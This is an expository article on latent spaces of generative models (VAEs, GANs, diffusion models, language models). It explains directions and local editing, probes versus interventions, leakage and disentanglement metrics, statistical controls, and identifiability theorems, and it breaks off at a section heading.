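# Regions, directions and local editing in the latent spaces of generative models

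## What a latent space is and what it would mean to edit at a location in it

A generative model is a computer program that has learned from many examples, such as photographs or pages of text, to produce new items of the same kind. Between its input and its output, it works on lists of numbers called vectors. The model's latent space is the set of internal vectors from which it produces its outputs, or through which it computes them. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper and a list of three marks a point in a room, so researchers also call a list of 512 numbers a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Much work on image generators and language models assumes that position in such a space carries meaning, for example that the vectors of smiling faces lie near one another, and that a suitable shift of any face's vector adds a smile without changing the rest of the face.

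The decoder is the part of a model that turns a latent vector into an output. It is a neural network, which is a series of layers that each do simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to every sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The image generator that Radford, Metz and Chintala described in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) takes a latent vector of 100 numbers. It spreads them over a small grid with many values in each cell, and four further layers enlarge the grid into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, so the same 100 numbers always give the same picture.

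### Four kinds of model and their latent spaces

An autoencoder pairs a decoder with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short vector called its code. The codes make up the latent space. Nothing in a plain autoencoder prevents them from gathering in isolated clusters with large empty regions between, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes, and a vector picked from an empty region may decode to nothing recognisable. The variational autoencoder (VAE) of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, counters this. For each image x its encoder gives a small cloud of possible codes z, with a mean and a spread for every coordinate, and training maximises

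E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The term E[log p(x|z)] is high when the decoder reconstructs the image x well from codes z drawn from q(z|x), the distribution the encoder assigns to that image. The KL term measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z), a standard distribution centered at zero that all images share. Subtracting the KL term from the first term in the training objective pulls the codes of different images together and leaves fewer gaps between them.

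A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its decoder, called the generator, turns a random vector into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the two train against each other. GANs now serve mainly as an auxiliary to other models, according to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), but researchers have studied their latent spaces closely. StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates images of faces, cars and bedrooms, has several latent spaces in sequence. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) reports that the version for 1024 by 1024 pixel images turns its random vector into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers, and that into 9,088 channel values. Of these, 6,048 scale the feature maps, the grids of values the generator uses to build the image, and 3,040 act where it converts feature maps to colour.

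A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) applied this process to compressed images instead of pixels. An autoencoder first shrinks each training image to a grid with several numbers in every cell, and the diffusion network learns to remove noise from such grids. The decoder then turns a finished grid into a picture in one pass. With an eightfold reduction in height and width, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Three things can therefore serve as the latent space: the starting noise, the compressed grid, and the vectors in the diffusion network's inner layers. They are organised differently. The grid resembles a small picture, and autoencoders trained to reproduce pixels arrange images by appearance.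 *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports that the vectors of images with similar captions were more scattered in a space of this sort than in any of three newer spaces built around content.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. In an early design, used in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013), a single hidden vector s(t) summarizes the sentence so far. The network computes s(t) from the current word w(t) and the previous hidden vector, s(t) = f(Uw(t) + Ws(t−1)), and then computes the probabilities from s(t). Current language models use a design called the Transformer, which has many layers, each of which computes a vector for every token position. These vectors, called activations, make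 up the latent space, although no single one represents the whole text. The layers after a given activation act as the decoder. Each token they produce becomes input for later tokens, so changing one activation can alter all the text that follows.

### The basic terms in a space of two dimensions

Few models have a space with few enough dimensions to draw, though *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (2024) mentions a simple GAN in which every space is two-dimensional. In an invented model with a two-dimensional latent space, the latent vector is (a, b), and the decoder draws a face with a mouth curve of 10a and a hair brightness of 50 + 20b + 8a². A mouth curve above zero is a smile.

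The numbers a and b are the coordinates. A region is a connected part of the space whose points give outputs of one kind. In the invented model, smiling faces fill the half of the plane where a is above zero, and faces with hair brighter than 70 fill the area above a bent line. A direction is a vector that one adds, in a chosen amount, to change the output. *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019) found a direction for smiling by encoding 2,000 smiling and 2,000 non-smiling faces and subtracting the average code of the non-smiling faces from that of the smiling faces. If those averages were (−0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3) in the invented model, the direction would be (1.0, 0.2).

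To edit a photograph, we encode it as a point such as (−0.5, 0.4), add α times the direction, decode the result, and compare the new picture with the old.

| α | Latent vector | Mouth curve | Hair brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.5, 0.4) | −5 | 60 |
| 0.1 | (−0.4, 0.42) | −4 | 59.7 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.6) | 5 | 64 |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.8) | 15 | 84 |

The mouth follows α exactly. The hair hardly changes up to α = 0.5, is slightly brighter at α = 1 and is fair at α = 2. This unwanted change is called leakage, and its size depends on the distance moved.

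The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output value changes for a small change in each latent value. At the starting point, a small increase in a raises the mouth curve at a rate of 10 and lowers the hair brightness at a rate of 8, while a small increase in b does not change the mouth curve and raises the hair brightness at a rate of 20. These rates predict that hair brightness falls by 4 for each unit of α in the direction (1.0, 0.2). The prediction is nearly right at α = 0.1, but at α = 1 it gives a brightness of 56 and the decoder gives 64. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty for image generators that carry noise to an image along a non-linear path, where an approximation around one point reveals little about the whole.

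A manifold is a curve or surface, possibly bent, that the vectors a model produces in normal use lie on or near. If a photographer runs the invented encoder only on photos of people whose hair has a brightness of 60, every code falls on the curve b = 0.5 − 0.4a². The straight edit ends at (0.5, 0.6), off the curve. An edit that follows the curve ends at (0.5, 0.4), where the face has the same smile as the straight edit gives but keeps its original hair.

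### Three meanings of "local"

People call an edit local when it changes few pixels or words, only one attribute, or only a small part of the latent vector. These three properties often occur together in demonstrations, but none implies another.

An edit that changes little of the latent vector can still affect much of the picture. Each of the 3,040 colour channels in StyleGAN2 is a single number, but Wu and colleagues found that none had a localised effect; these channels alter the picture as a whole. Single coordinates of the 512-number vector usually affect several attributes at once. Even in the compressed grid of a diffusion model, where each cell corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, changing one cell can affect pixels outside its patch. In *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, Bradbury and Zhong (2025) slightly changed one latent cell in the autoencoder of FLUX.1, a text-to-image model.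 The picture changed most around the matching patch and faintly everywhere else. On images 256 pixels wide, a circle needed a radius of about 105 pixels to contain 90% of the change.

A change confined to a few pixels can be broad in the other senses. When Bradbury and Zhong altered one pixel and encoded the image again, the difference spread over much of the grid. A small area can also hold several attributes, so new hair may differ from the old in both colour and length. In text, replacing the single word "asked" with "begged" shifts both the tone of the sentence and the standing of the speaker.

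Changing one attribute may require changes throughout an image or text. Turning day into night alters nearly every pixel of a landscape, and moving a story from the past tense to the present alters most of its verbs. The change in the latent vector may be just as widespread, because a direction computed as the difference between two average latent vectors is normally nonzero in every coordinate.

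The three senses can still coincide. Wu and colleagues computed which pixels respond to each channel of the StyleGAN2 model for faces in 1,000 generated images, and compared those pixels with computer-made outlines of areas such as hair, mouth and clothes. Of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps, 1,871 acted consistently on one such area. Many of these also seemed to control one attribute, such as the presence of an earring. The researchers judged this by looking at the images, and they considered between four and ten of the ten most localised channels for each area to control something meaningful.

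### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that a latent space has meaningful locations may mean only that observers can see structure in it. A stronger claim is that the model uses this structure, so that changing it changes the output as predicted. The strongest is that a person can rely on the structure to make the edit they want. Evidence has accumulated since 2013, roughly in order from the weakest claim to the strongest.

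Word vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model stores for its vocabulary, were the first well-known case. Mikolov and colleagues answered the question "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman, which gave a vector very close to the one for queen. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the method got almost 40% right, compared with a small fraction of one per cent for guessing. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that part of this success came from the test, because the standard software never returns a word from the question. Without that rule, accuracy on a widely used set of questions fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the sum was still closest to a word in the question, giving answers such as "king" instead of "queen".

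*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) still found the structure using a better test, which compared the shifts between true pairs (France to Paris, China to Beijing) with the shifts between shuffled ones (France to Beijing, China to Paris). In several sets of word vectors, the true shifts were more nearly parallel, but not parallel enough to make the arithmetic work on their own. It is less certain that "direction" is the right description, because *Rotate King to get Queen* (Ethayarajh, 2019) solved the same kind of analogy almost as accurately by rotating vectors as by adding to them.

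The answers in these word tests come from searching a list, so the model doesn't have to generate anything. Radford and colleagues tried the same arithmetic in a GAN, whose generator turns the resulting vector into an image. They took the vector for a man with glasses, subtracted the vector for a man without glasses and added the vector for a woman without glasses, and the generator produced a woman with glasses. The results were unstable with single examples but consistent when they averaged three examples of each. They also tested more directly whether a generator uses particular features, this time in a model that generates bedrooms. They marked windows in generated images, identified 200 feature maps associated with the windows and switched those maps off. The new bedrooms mostly had other objects where the windows would have been.

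Comparable tests now exist for diffusion transformers, the networks behind many current image generators. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) studies the few coordinates of the inner activations whose values far exceed the rest. Setting them to zero badly damaged the images from all five models tested, while zeroing equally many weak coordinates had little effect. The models clearly depend on these coordinates, but this damage doesn't show that changing them can produce a predicted edit. Another test came closer to showing this. Copying the large values from one image's computation into another's, within the outline of the main subject, produced pictures that combined the two.

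To control an edit reliably, a person must know beforehand what will change, what will stay the same and how far the shift can go. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) reported that adding more of a smile direction strengthened the smile while other facial attributes stayed the same, and supported this with rows of sample faces. These samples are weak evidence without a measure of how much the other attributes changed. Related arithmetic has since been applied to diffusion models. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) credits Kwon and colleagues with showing in 2023 that adding vectors in an inner layer can modify specific attributes. *ELROND* (2026) adds a direction d, scaled by λ, to the vector e of one word in the prompt (e′ = e + λd), and reports limited interference when two subjects in the same image receive different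 directions.

The transplants of Turri and colleagues show how much such control can depend on extra components. On FLUX.1-schnell, when they left out the outline, a score that rewards resemblance to both original images fell from 20.1 to 3.0 because the result became nearly a copy of one original. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) judge that directions in diffusion models are less closely tied to meanings than those in GANs. They add that even in a GAN, 512 sliders, one for each coordinate, would give access to the whole space but would be far too many for a person to set by hand.

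## How to test whether an edit is local and its location real

Many claims about latent spaces begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a latent vector. If a probe can accurately tell from a face's vector whether the face is smiling, the vector contains that information. This does not show that the model stores the smile along the probe's direction, or that shifting the vector that way will add one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that the probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the attribute, as a word's frequency accompanies its part of speech, and that the model's later layers may never use what the probe has found.

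More probing cannot settle whether a location is real. Suppose that the coordinates a and b are equal in every vector the model normally produces, and that the decoder draws the mouth from a alone. A probe that receives only b predicts the smile perfectly, yet changing b leaves the mouth as it was. The only way to find this out is to set b to a new value, which is called an intervention, and decode the result.

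*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that, in models that handle text and images together, a successful probe does not guarantee a successful intervention. In Chameleon-7B, a probe could read spatial information from one layer, and an intervention along a single direction worked. In the part of BAGEL that interprets its input, a probe also succeeded, but no intervention had a specifically spatial effect. Removing 16 directions lowered the model's score by 32.3 percentage points on a control task and by only 19.7 on the spatial one. Amnesic probing, a 2021 method described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), similarly removes the directions from which linear probes can predict a property, then measures how the model's behaviour changes. Its inventors concluded that a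 probe's accuracy does not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

Interventions can also mislead, because a single intervention that changes nothing is only weak evidence that a location plays no part. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple network that copies its input X to two internal values, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still carries the input. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network does use A.

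### Does the target change steadily?

To test a direction u from a latent vector z, a researcher decodes z + αu for several values of α and measures the target attribute in each picture, usually with a separate classifier trained on labelled photographs. The classifier's raw score rises with the evidence for the attribute. It should increase steadily with α, and the direction's useful range ends where the score flattens or falls. Some attributes, such as wearing sunglasses, do not come in degrees. Aoshima and Matsubara (2022) note in *Deep Curvilinear Editing* that their method cannot handle this attribute because it assumes continuous change.

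The same α can produce a slight edit with one method and a drastic one with another, so comparisons need a common scale. Wu and colleagues chose each method's step so that the target's score changed by the same amount, 1.5 standard deviations in their sample pictures. Pajouheshgar, Zhang and Süsstrunk (2021), in *Optimizing Latent Space Directions for GAN-Based Local Image Editing*, instead matched edits by LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look overall. Matching by target score is better for measuring leakage, since it shows how much other attributes change for a given change in the target.

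Most methods look better when the steps are small, especially those that find directions from the Jacobian at the starting point. Pajouheshgar and colleagues compared edits of mouths and hair at increasing step sizes and found that the channels identified by Wu and colleagues distorted the images at larger steps. They showed this with sample images, not with measurements over a large set.

### How much else changes?

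Wu and colleagues proposed Attribute Dependency (AD) to measure leakage. They start from images without the target attribute t, move them towards it, and record the change Δlᵢ in the classifier score of every other attribute i:

mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σ |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ)]

max-AD = E[max |Δlᵢ| / σ(lᵢ)]

The sum and the maximum run over the k attributes other than t, and E is the average over the edited images. Dividing by σ(lᵢ), the standard deviation of the score over many generated images, puts all attributes on one scale. The published formulas lack the absolute-value bars, but without them a rise in apparent age would cancel a fall in the score for glasses. Mean-AD and max-AD are both useful because they can differ widely. If an edit moves one of 30 other attributes by 1.5 standard deviations and no others, mean-AD is 0.05 and max-AD is 1.5.

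Leakage, the change in attributes that an edit was not meant to alter, can exceed the intended change. Aoshima and Matsubara measured it in StyleGAN2 faces as a percentage of the change in the target attribute. With one method that adds fixed vectors, editing bangs produced leakage of 175% in age and 172% in gender. Editing age produced leakage of 63% in bangs, so leakage between two attributes need not be equal both ways. They also used a face-recognition network to check whether the edited picture still showed the same person, which can catch changes to the face that none of the chosen attributes covers.

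For edits that should stay in one area, the natural measure is the share of pixel change inside a mask, an outline that a segmentation network draws around, say, the mouth. If x is the original picture and x′ the edited one, then

share inside = Σ m(p) |x′(p) − x(p)|² / Σ |x′(p) − x(p)|²,

where both sums run over all pixels p. The weight m(p) is the average of the masks before and after the edit, because a smile moves the outline of the mouth. Pajouheshgar and colleagues wrote this score for the generator's inner feature maps and searched for directions that maximise it; the version here puts pixels in their place.

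The share of the change that falls inside the mask depends on the mask's size. A change spread evenly over the picture scores 0.30 for hair that fills 30% of it and 0.04 for a mouth that fills 4%. Wu and colleagues corrected for size when they matched channels to regions. They took as many of a channel's most responsive pixels as the region contains, counted how many fell inside the region and divided by the square of its area. This gives extra weight to close matches on small regions but, like the Jacobian, describes only very small steps.

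Mask shares and Attribute Dependency detect different failures. An edit meant to add a smile can also add lipstick and still have a perfect mask share. If no classifier covers wallpaper, Attribute Dependency can be zero even when the edit changes the wallpaper.

### When the measuring classifier mixes attributes

Naveh and Hel-Or (2022), in *Multi-Directional Subspace Editing in Style-Space*, simultaneously made independently chosen changes to pose, smile, age, gender and glasses in 1,000 generated faces, then measured the correlations between the resulting changes in the attributes' scores. If each edit changed only its own attribute, the correlations would be near zero. Across four editing methods, the correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 for smile and pose, but from 0.36 to 0.60 for age and glasses. Naveh and Hel-Or point to FFHQ, the photographs StyleGAN was trained on, in which younger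 people are less likely to wear glasses.

Their classifiers for age and glasses were also trained on FFHQ. An age classifier trained on such photographs can learn to treat glasses as a sign of age, and its score would then rise if an edit added glasses without changing the face. The correlation might therefore come from the generator, the direction or the classifier. One way to isolate the classifier's effect is to draw glasses onto real photographs with ordinary image-editing software. Any rise in the age score is then the classifier's error. A second classifier trained on other photographs, or human raters, would also help.

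A classifier can miss real leakage as well as detect leakage that isn't there. Naveh and Hel-Or trained their directions to keep classifier scores for the other attributes fixed, then used the same classifiers to compare methods. Such training can produce changes that people notice but the classifiers miss, so their method's low correlations are weaker evidence than they would be with classifiers not used in training. Their method also scored best at preserving identity on a separate face-recognition network, which makes it less likely that its whole advantage comes from reusing the classifiers.

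### Scoring a whole set of coordinates

The measures so far apply to a single edit. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores for a complete set of coordinates: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot with five known factors, two for viewing angle and three for colour. For each factor j, they trained a regression to predict the factor from the latent vector and recorded how much each coordinate i contributed to the prediction as Rᵢⱼ.

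Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor. With K factors, Pᵢⱼ is coordinate i's importance for factor j divided by its total importance for all factors, and

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

A coordinate that matters for a single factor scores 1, and one that matters equally for all scores 0. With two factors, importances of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53. The overall score D is an average that gives important coordinates more weight. Completeness is high if each factor depends on only one coordinate. With L coordinates, Qᵢⱼ is coordinate i's share of the total importance for factor j, and

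Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ,

averaged over the factors. Informativeness measures how well the regressions predict. Eastwood and Williams reported the prediction error itself, while Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use one minus the error, so that 1 is the best value for all three.

A space can have useful directions and still get a low disentanglement score (D). Eastwood and colleagues describe a space where each coordinate is an equal mixture of all the factors. Linear regression recovers every factor perfectly, but D is 0 because the factors lie along directions that are not aligned with the coordinate axes. The entropy formula can also give good coordinates a low score. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives an example where a coordinate reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly, and the score is only 0.6.

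The type of regression can also change which model scores higher. With linear regression in the teapot experiment, a standard VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and a variant called β-VAE scored 0.66. With random forests, which can fit curved relationships, the VAE scored 0.86 and the β-VAE scored 0.90.

Photographs have no list of known factors, so Wu and colleagues applied DCI to StyleGAN2 with labels from 40 face classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough, and for each one used only the highest-scoring 2% of images and the lowest-scoring 2%. Because the labels come from classifiers, any classifier errors that mix up attributes also affect the DCI scores. DCI is also a form of probing. It involves no edit, so an intervention is still needed to confirm a good score.

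### What to compare the result with

Almost any large step in a latent space changes a face somehow, so the first comparison is with random directions of equal length. If latent vectors normally vary much more along some directions than others, a fair random direction should also have about as much variation along it as the tested one. Another control is a direction taken from a different example. Wang and Ma (2026), in *A Patch is More Than a Token*, used both controls on DINOv3, a network that turns images into vectors but does not generate images. They recorded how the vector for one small patch of an image changed over 32 slightly different views, fitted a low-dimensional surface to the vectors from 16 views and tested it on those from the other 16.

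| Surface | Variation explained in the unused views |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the same patch | 71–80% |
| Same shape, turned at random | 0.6–2% |
| Fitted to another patch | 7–12% |
| Shared surface, estimated without this patch's own views | 11–20% |

Many patches share some structure, but most of a patch's structure is specific to it. A direction borrowed from another image should fail at a location claimed to be specific to one image, but should succeed if the claim is that one smile direction works for all faces.

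Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network shows how much of a finding comes from the method or the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested how well probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using BERT, a language model, and 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a second test, on the model Pythia-160m, much of the apparent information about location was in the stored word vectors of place names before any layer had processed them. These vectors explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers stayed significantly above the random ones.

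In the paper, the p-value for such comparisons is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of controls and k is the number that score at least as well as the real result. With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Searching a latent space coordinate by coordinate can produce false matches if you don't correct for the number of tests. Testing all 9,088 channel values of StyleGAN2 at the usual 5% threshold would give about 450 matches for an attribute that no channel affects. In 2009, researchers found apparent brain responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people because they tested many points in the scan without this correction.

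An untrained image generator is a useful control for the search that comes before an edit, for example to check how many "mouth channels" a selection rule finds when the weights are random. It can't be used to test the effect of a smile edit, because it produces no faces.

Probes also need a control task with random labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* cites a probe that reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on such a control, so its accuracy revealed little about the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe shows only that a linear rule cannot recover the property at that one place in the network.

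The last comparison is between the edit and the simplest way of getting the same result, which in a text-to-image model may be adding "smiling" to the prompt while keeping the starting noise fixed. A direction is worth finding if it allows finer steps than the prompt, or if it changes the rest of the image less for the same amount of smile.

### New examples and the order of edits

A direction can, by chance, fit the examples used to find it. In a space of 512 dimensions, a linear probe can almost always perfectly separate 20 faces labelled "smiling" from 20 others, even if the labels are random. A test must therefore use faces that weren't used to find the direction. Faces of a different kind, such as children or people in profile, make a harder test than more faces of the same kind. Neither test shows whether the model would have the same direction if it were trained again.

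A user who makes several edits also needs to know whether their order matters. Two edits commute if both orders give the same result. Adding fixed vectors always commutes, since z + u + v = z + v + u. Edits whose direction depends on the position usually don't commute. Suppose one edit raises a by 1 and another raises b by the current value of a. Starting from (a, b) = (1, 0), the first edit followed by the second gives (2, 2), and the opposite order gives (2, 1).

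Aoshima and Matsubara measured how much the order of two edits matters on StyleGAN2 faces, using three pairs of attributes. Attribute scores differed between the two orders by at most 0.15% with fixed vectors, and by 1.3% to 11.4% with WarpedGANSpace, whose directions depend on position. Their own method uses curved paths that commute by design, and its differences stayed below 0.7%. This test does not measure leakage, and the fixed vectors' bangs edit changed age by 175% even though those vectors commuted almost perfectly.

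### An invented example

Suppose a researcher finds a smile direction from 1,000 generated faces and tests it on 200 others, along with 100 random directions of the same length. All the figures in this example are invented. The mouth mask covers 4% of the picture. The researcher measures changes in the classifier scores in standard deviations of those scores and averages their absolute values. The smile direction raises the smile score on nearly every face.

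| Direction | Step | Smile | Age | Glasses | Share inside mouth mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.62 |
| Smile | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Smile | 4 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Random | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Random | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Random | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The smile grows in proportion to the step size up to 2, then more slowly. If none of the 100 random directions changed the smile score by as much as 1.6 at step 2, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The direction therefore has a real effect on the smile, and it works on new faces.

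At step 2, mean-AD over the two other attributes is 0.15, and neither changes more than it does with random directions, so any move of that length may cause this much leakage. At step 4, mean-AD is 0.8 and both attributes change more than they do with random directions, so distance alone does not explain the leakage.

At step 2, 55% of the change falls inside the mouth mask, compared with 5% for random directions, so the edit is concentrated on the mouth. At least some of the other 45% is not leakage, because a smile also lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes. By step 4, most of the change lies outside the mask, so the edit is no longer local by this measure.

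The table doesn't establish that the large edit makes people look older. A broad smile creases the skin around the eyes, and an age classifier may count the creases as wrinkles. The researcher also didn't measure whether hair or background changed, or whether the word "smiling" in a prompt would have worked as well.

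## What training does and does not fix about coordinates and distances

Training adjusts a generative model until its outputs resemble the training data, both in what appears and how often. Many arrangements of the latent space give exactly the same outputs with the same probabilities, so this goal alone cannot determine which arrangement a model will have. Training the model again with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, may therefore produce a different arrangement.

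### Why an axis can be arbitrary

Take the invented face model without its bent term, so that the mouth curve is 10a and the hair brightness is 50 + 20b. Let a and b be independent and follow the standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Here a controls only the smile and b only the hair. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives the coordinates

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

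A second decoder first undoes the rotation, with a = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, and then draws the face as before.

| Original (a, b) | Rotated (u, v) | Mouth curve | Hair brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | 10 | 50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 70 |
| (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 10 | 70 |

The probability density of this Gaussian depends only on the distance from the centre, and a² + b² = u² + v². The new coordinates are therefore also independent standard Gaussians, and each face is as probable as before. But raising u by 1 raises the mouth curve by 7.1 and the hair brightness by 14.1, while raising v by 1 lowers the mouth curve by 7.1 and raises the hair brightness by 14.1. No one can tell from any number of generated faces which decoder produced them. If both factors are on the same scale, Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score is 1 for the original coordinates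 and 0 for the rotated ones.

The rotation changes the shift that edits the smile from (1, 0) to (0.71, −0.71), but the edit stays the same. A researcher with labelled faces can find the smile direction in either space. But because the space can be rotated this way, there is no reason to expect that direction to lie along an axis or to have the same coordinates in another training run.

### What the theorems assume

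If the decoder is linear, the rotation trick fails for most non-Gaussian distributions. For example, two independent coordinates spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. When one rotated coordinate, u, reaches its maximum of 1.41, the other, v, must be 0, so u and v are not independent. Independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent factors from mixtures of them, relies on this loss of independence. If x = Bz and the coordinates of z are independent and non-Gaussian, the data determine the matrix B except for the order and scale of its columns. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that this result fails if even two of the coordinates are Gaussian.

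A non-linear decoder allows far more freedom. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights, and we replace each weight by its rank among people of the same height. The ranks are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and rank could be taken for the two underlying factors. Starting instead from weight, or from any smooth mixture of height and weight, would give another equally good pair. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces this construction to Darmois in the early 1950s. Hyvärinen and Pajunen studied it further in 1999, for independent factors and data with no time order. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes the solutions in that case as highly non-unique, but identifiable if the non-linearity is strongly restricted.

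Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar theorem about disentanglement. For any two or more independent coordinates with a probability density, infinitely many invertible relabellings keep the distribution the same and make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The proof converts each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotates, and converts the result back. If the coordinates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1.0, 0.0) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.71, −0.71) after rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.24). The relabelled points still fill the unit square evenly, so choosing a non-Gaussian distribution no longer rules out such relabellings. A decoder must be non-linear to undo this one, and neural network decoders are non-linear.

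The theorem rules out any method that uses only the outputs and works for every possible generative model. Locatello and colleagues add that real data may have structure that a suitably designed method could exploit. Success then depends on whether the assumptions built into the method suit the data.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested existing methods by training more than 12,000 models, combining six variants of the VAE, six strengths of the extra training term, 50 seeds and seven sets of images with known factors. The variant alone explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The variant and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. A good run with a poor setting often beat a bad run with a good setting. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably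 identify the good runs. Settings that scored best on one set of images did at least as well as a random choice on another set in only 59.3% of trials.

As the extra term was made stronger, the coordinates of codes sampled from the encoder's clouds generally became less dependent on one another. Unexpectedly, the coordinates of the clouds' means, which researchers usually take as the codes, became more dependent. The main exception was a variant that directly penalises correlation between the coordinates of the means. This evidence comes from VAEs with one convolutional design and ten latent coordinates, mostly on synthetic images with a few independent factors. It does not measure how much GANs or diffusion models vary between seeds.

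Extra information about each training example can remove much of the freedom in choosing coordinates. Suppose every face comes from one of two studios. In the first, a has a variance of 4 and b a variance of 1, and in the second the variances are swapped. The rotated coordinates u and v then have a correlation of −0.6 in the first studio and 0.6 in the second, so a model whose coordinates must be independent within each studio cannot use them.

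Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a general result of this kind and built a model on it, the iVAE. Their theorem assumes that different latent vectors give different outputs before any noise is added, and that the coordinates are independent once the side information, such as a class label or a time, is known. The side information must also change the coordinates' distributions in enough different ways. If there are n coordinates, each with k changing parameters, it must take at least nk + 1 values, so a space of 512 coordinates with one changing parameter each would need at least 513. Under some further conditions on smoothness and on the distributions, the data then determine the coordinates except for their order and a separate rescaling of each, which may be non-linear.

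The result fails if the coordinates are Gaussian and the side information shifts only their means. In the studio example, equal variances would leave u and v uncorrelated in both studios, so the rotated axes would be as good as the original ones. A text-to-image model's prompt also does not help fix the axes of the starting noise, because the noise has the same distribution for every prompt.

On synthetic data with five factors and 40 labelled segments, the iVAE's coordinates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while a plain VAE and two variants failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed that the theorem covers discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) write in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* that order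 in time can also supply the extra information.

Another approach, independent mechanism analysis, restricts the decoder by requiring the columns of its Jacobian to be at right angles, so that each coordinate changes the output in a direction perpendicular to the others. In the face model, the original columns (10, 0) and (0, 20) are at right angles, but the rotated ones, (7.1, 14.1) and (−7.1, 14.1), are not. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) reports proofs that this restriction excludes both Darmois's construction and the Gaussian relabelling, but describes full identifiability as an open question.

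### Why training can still favour some axes

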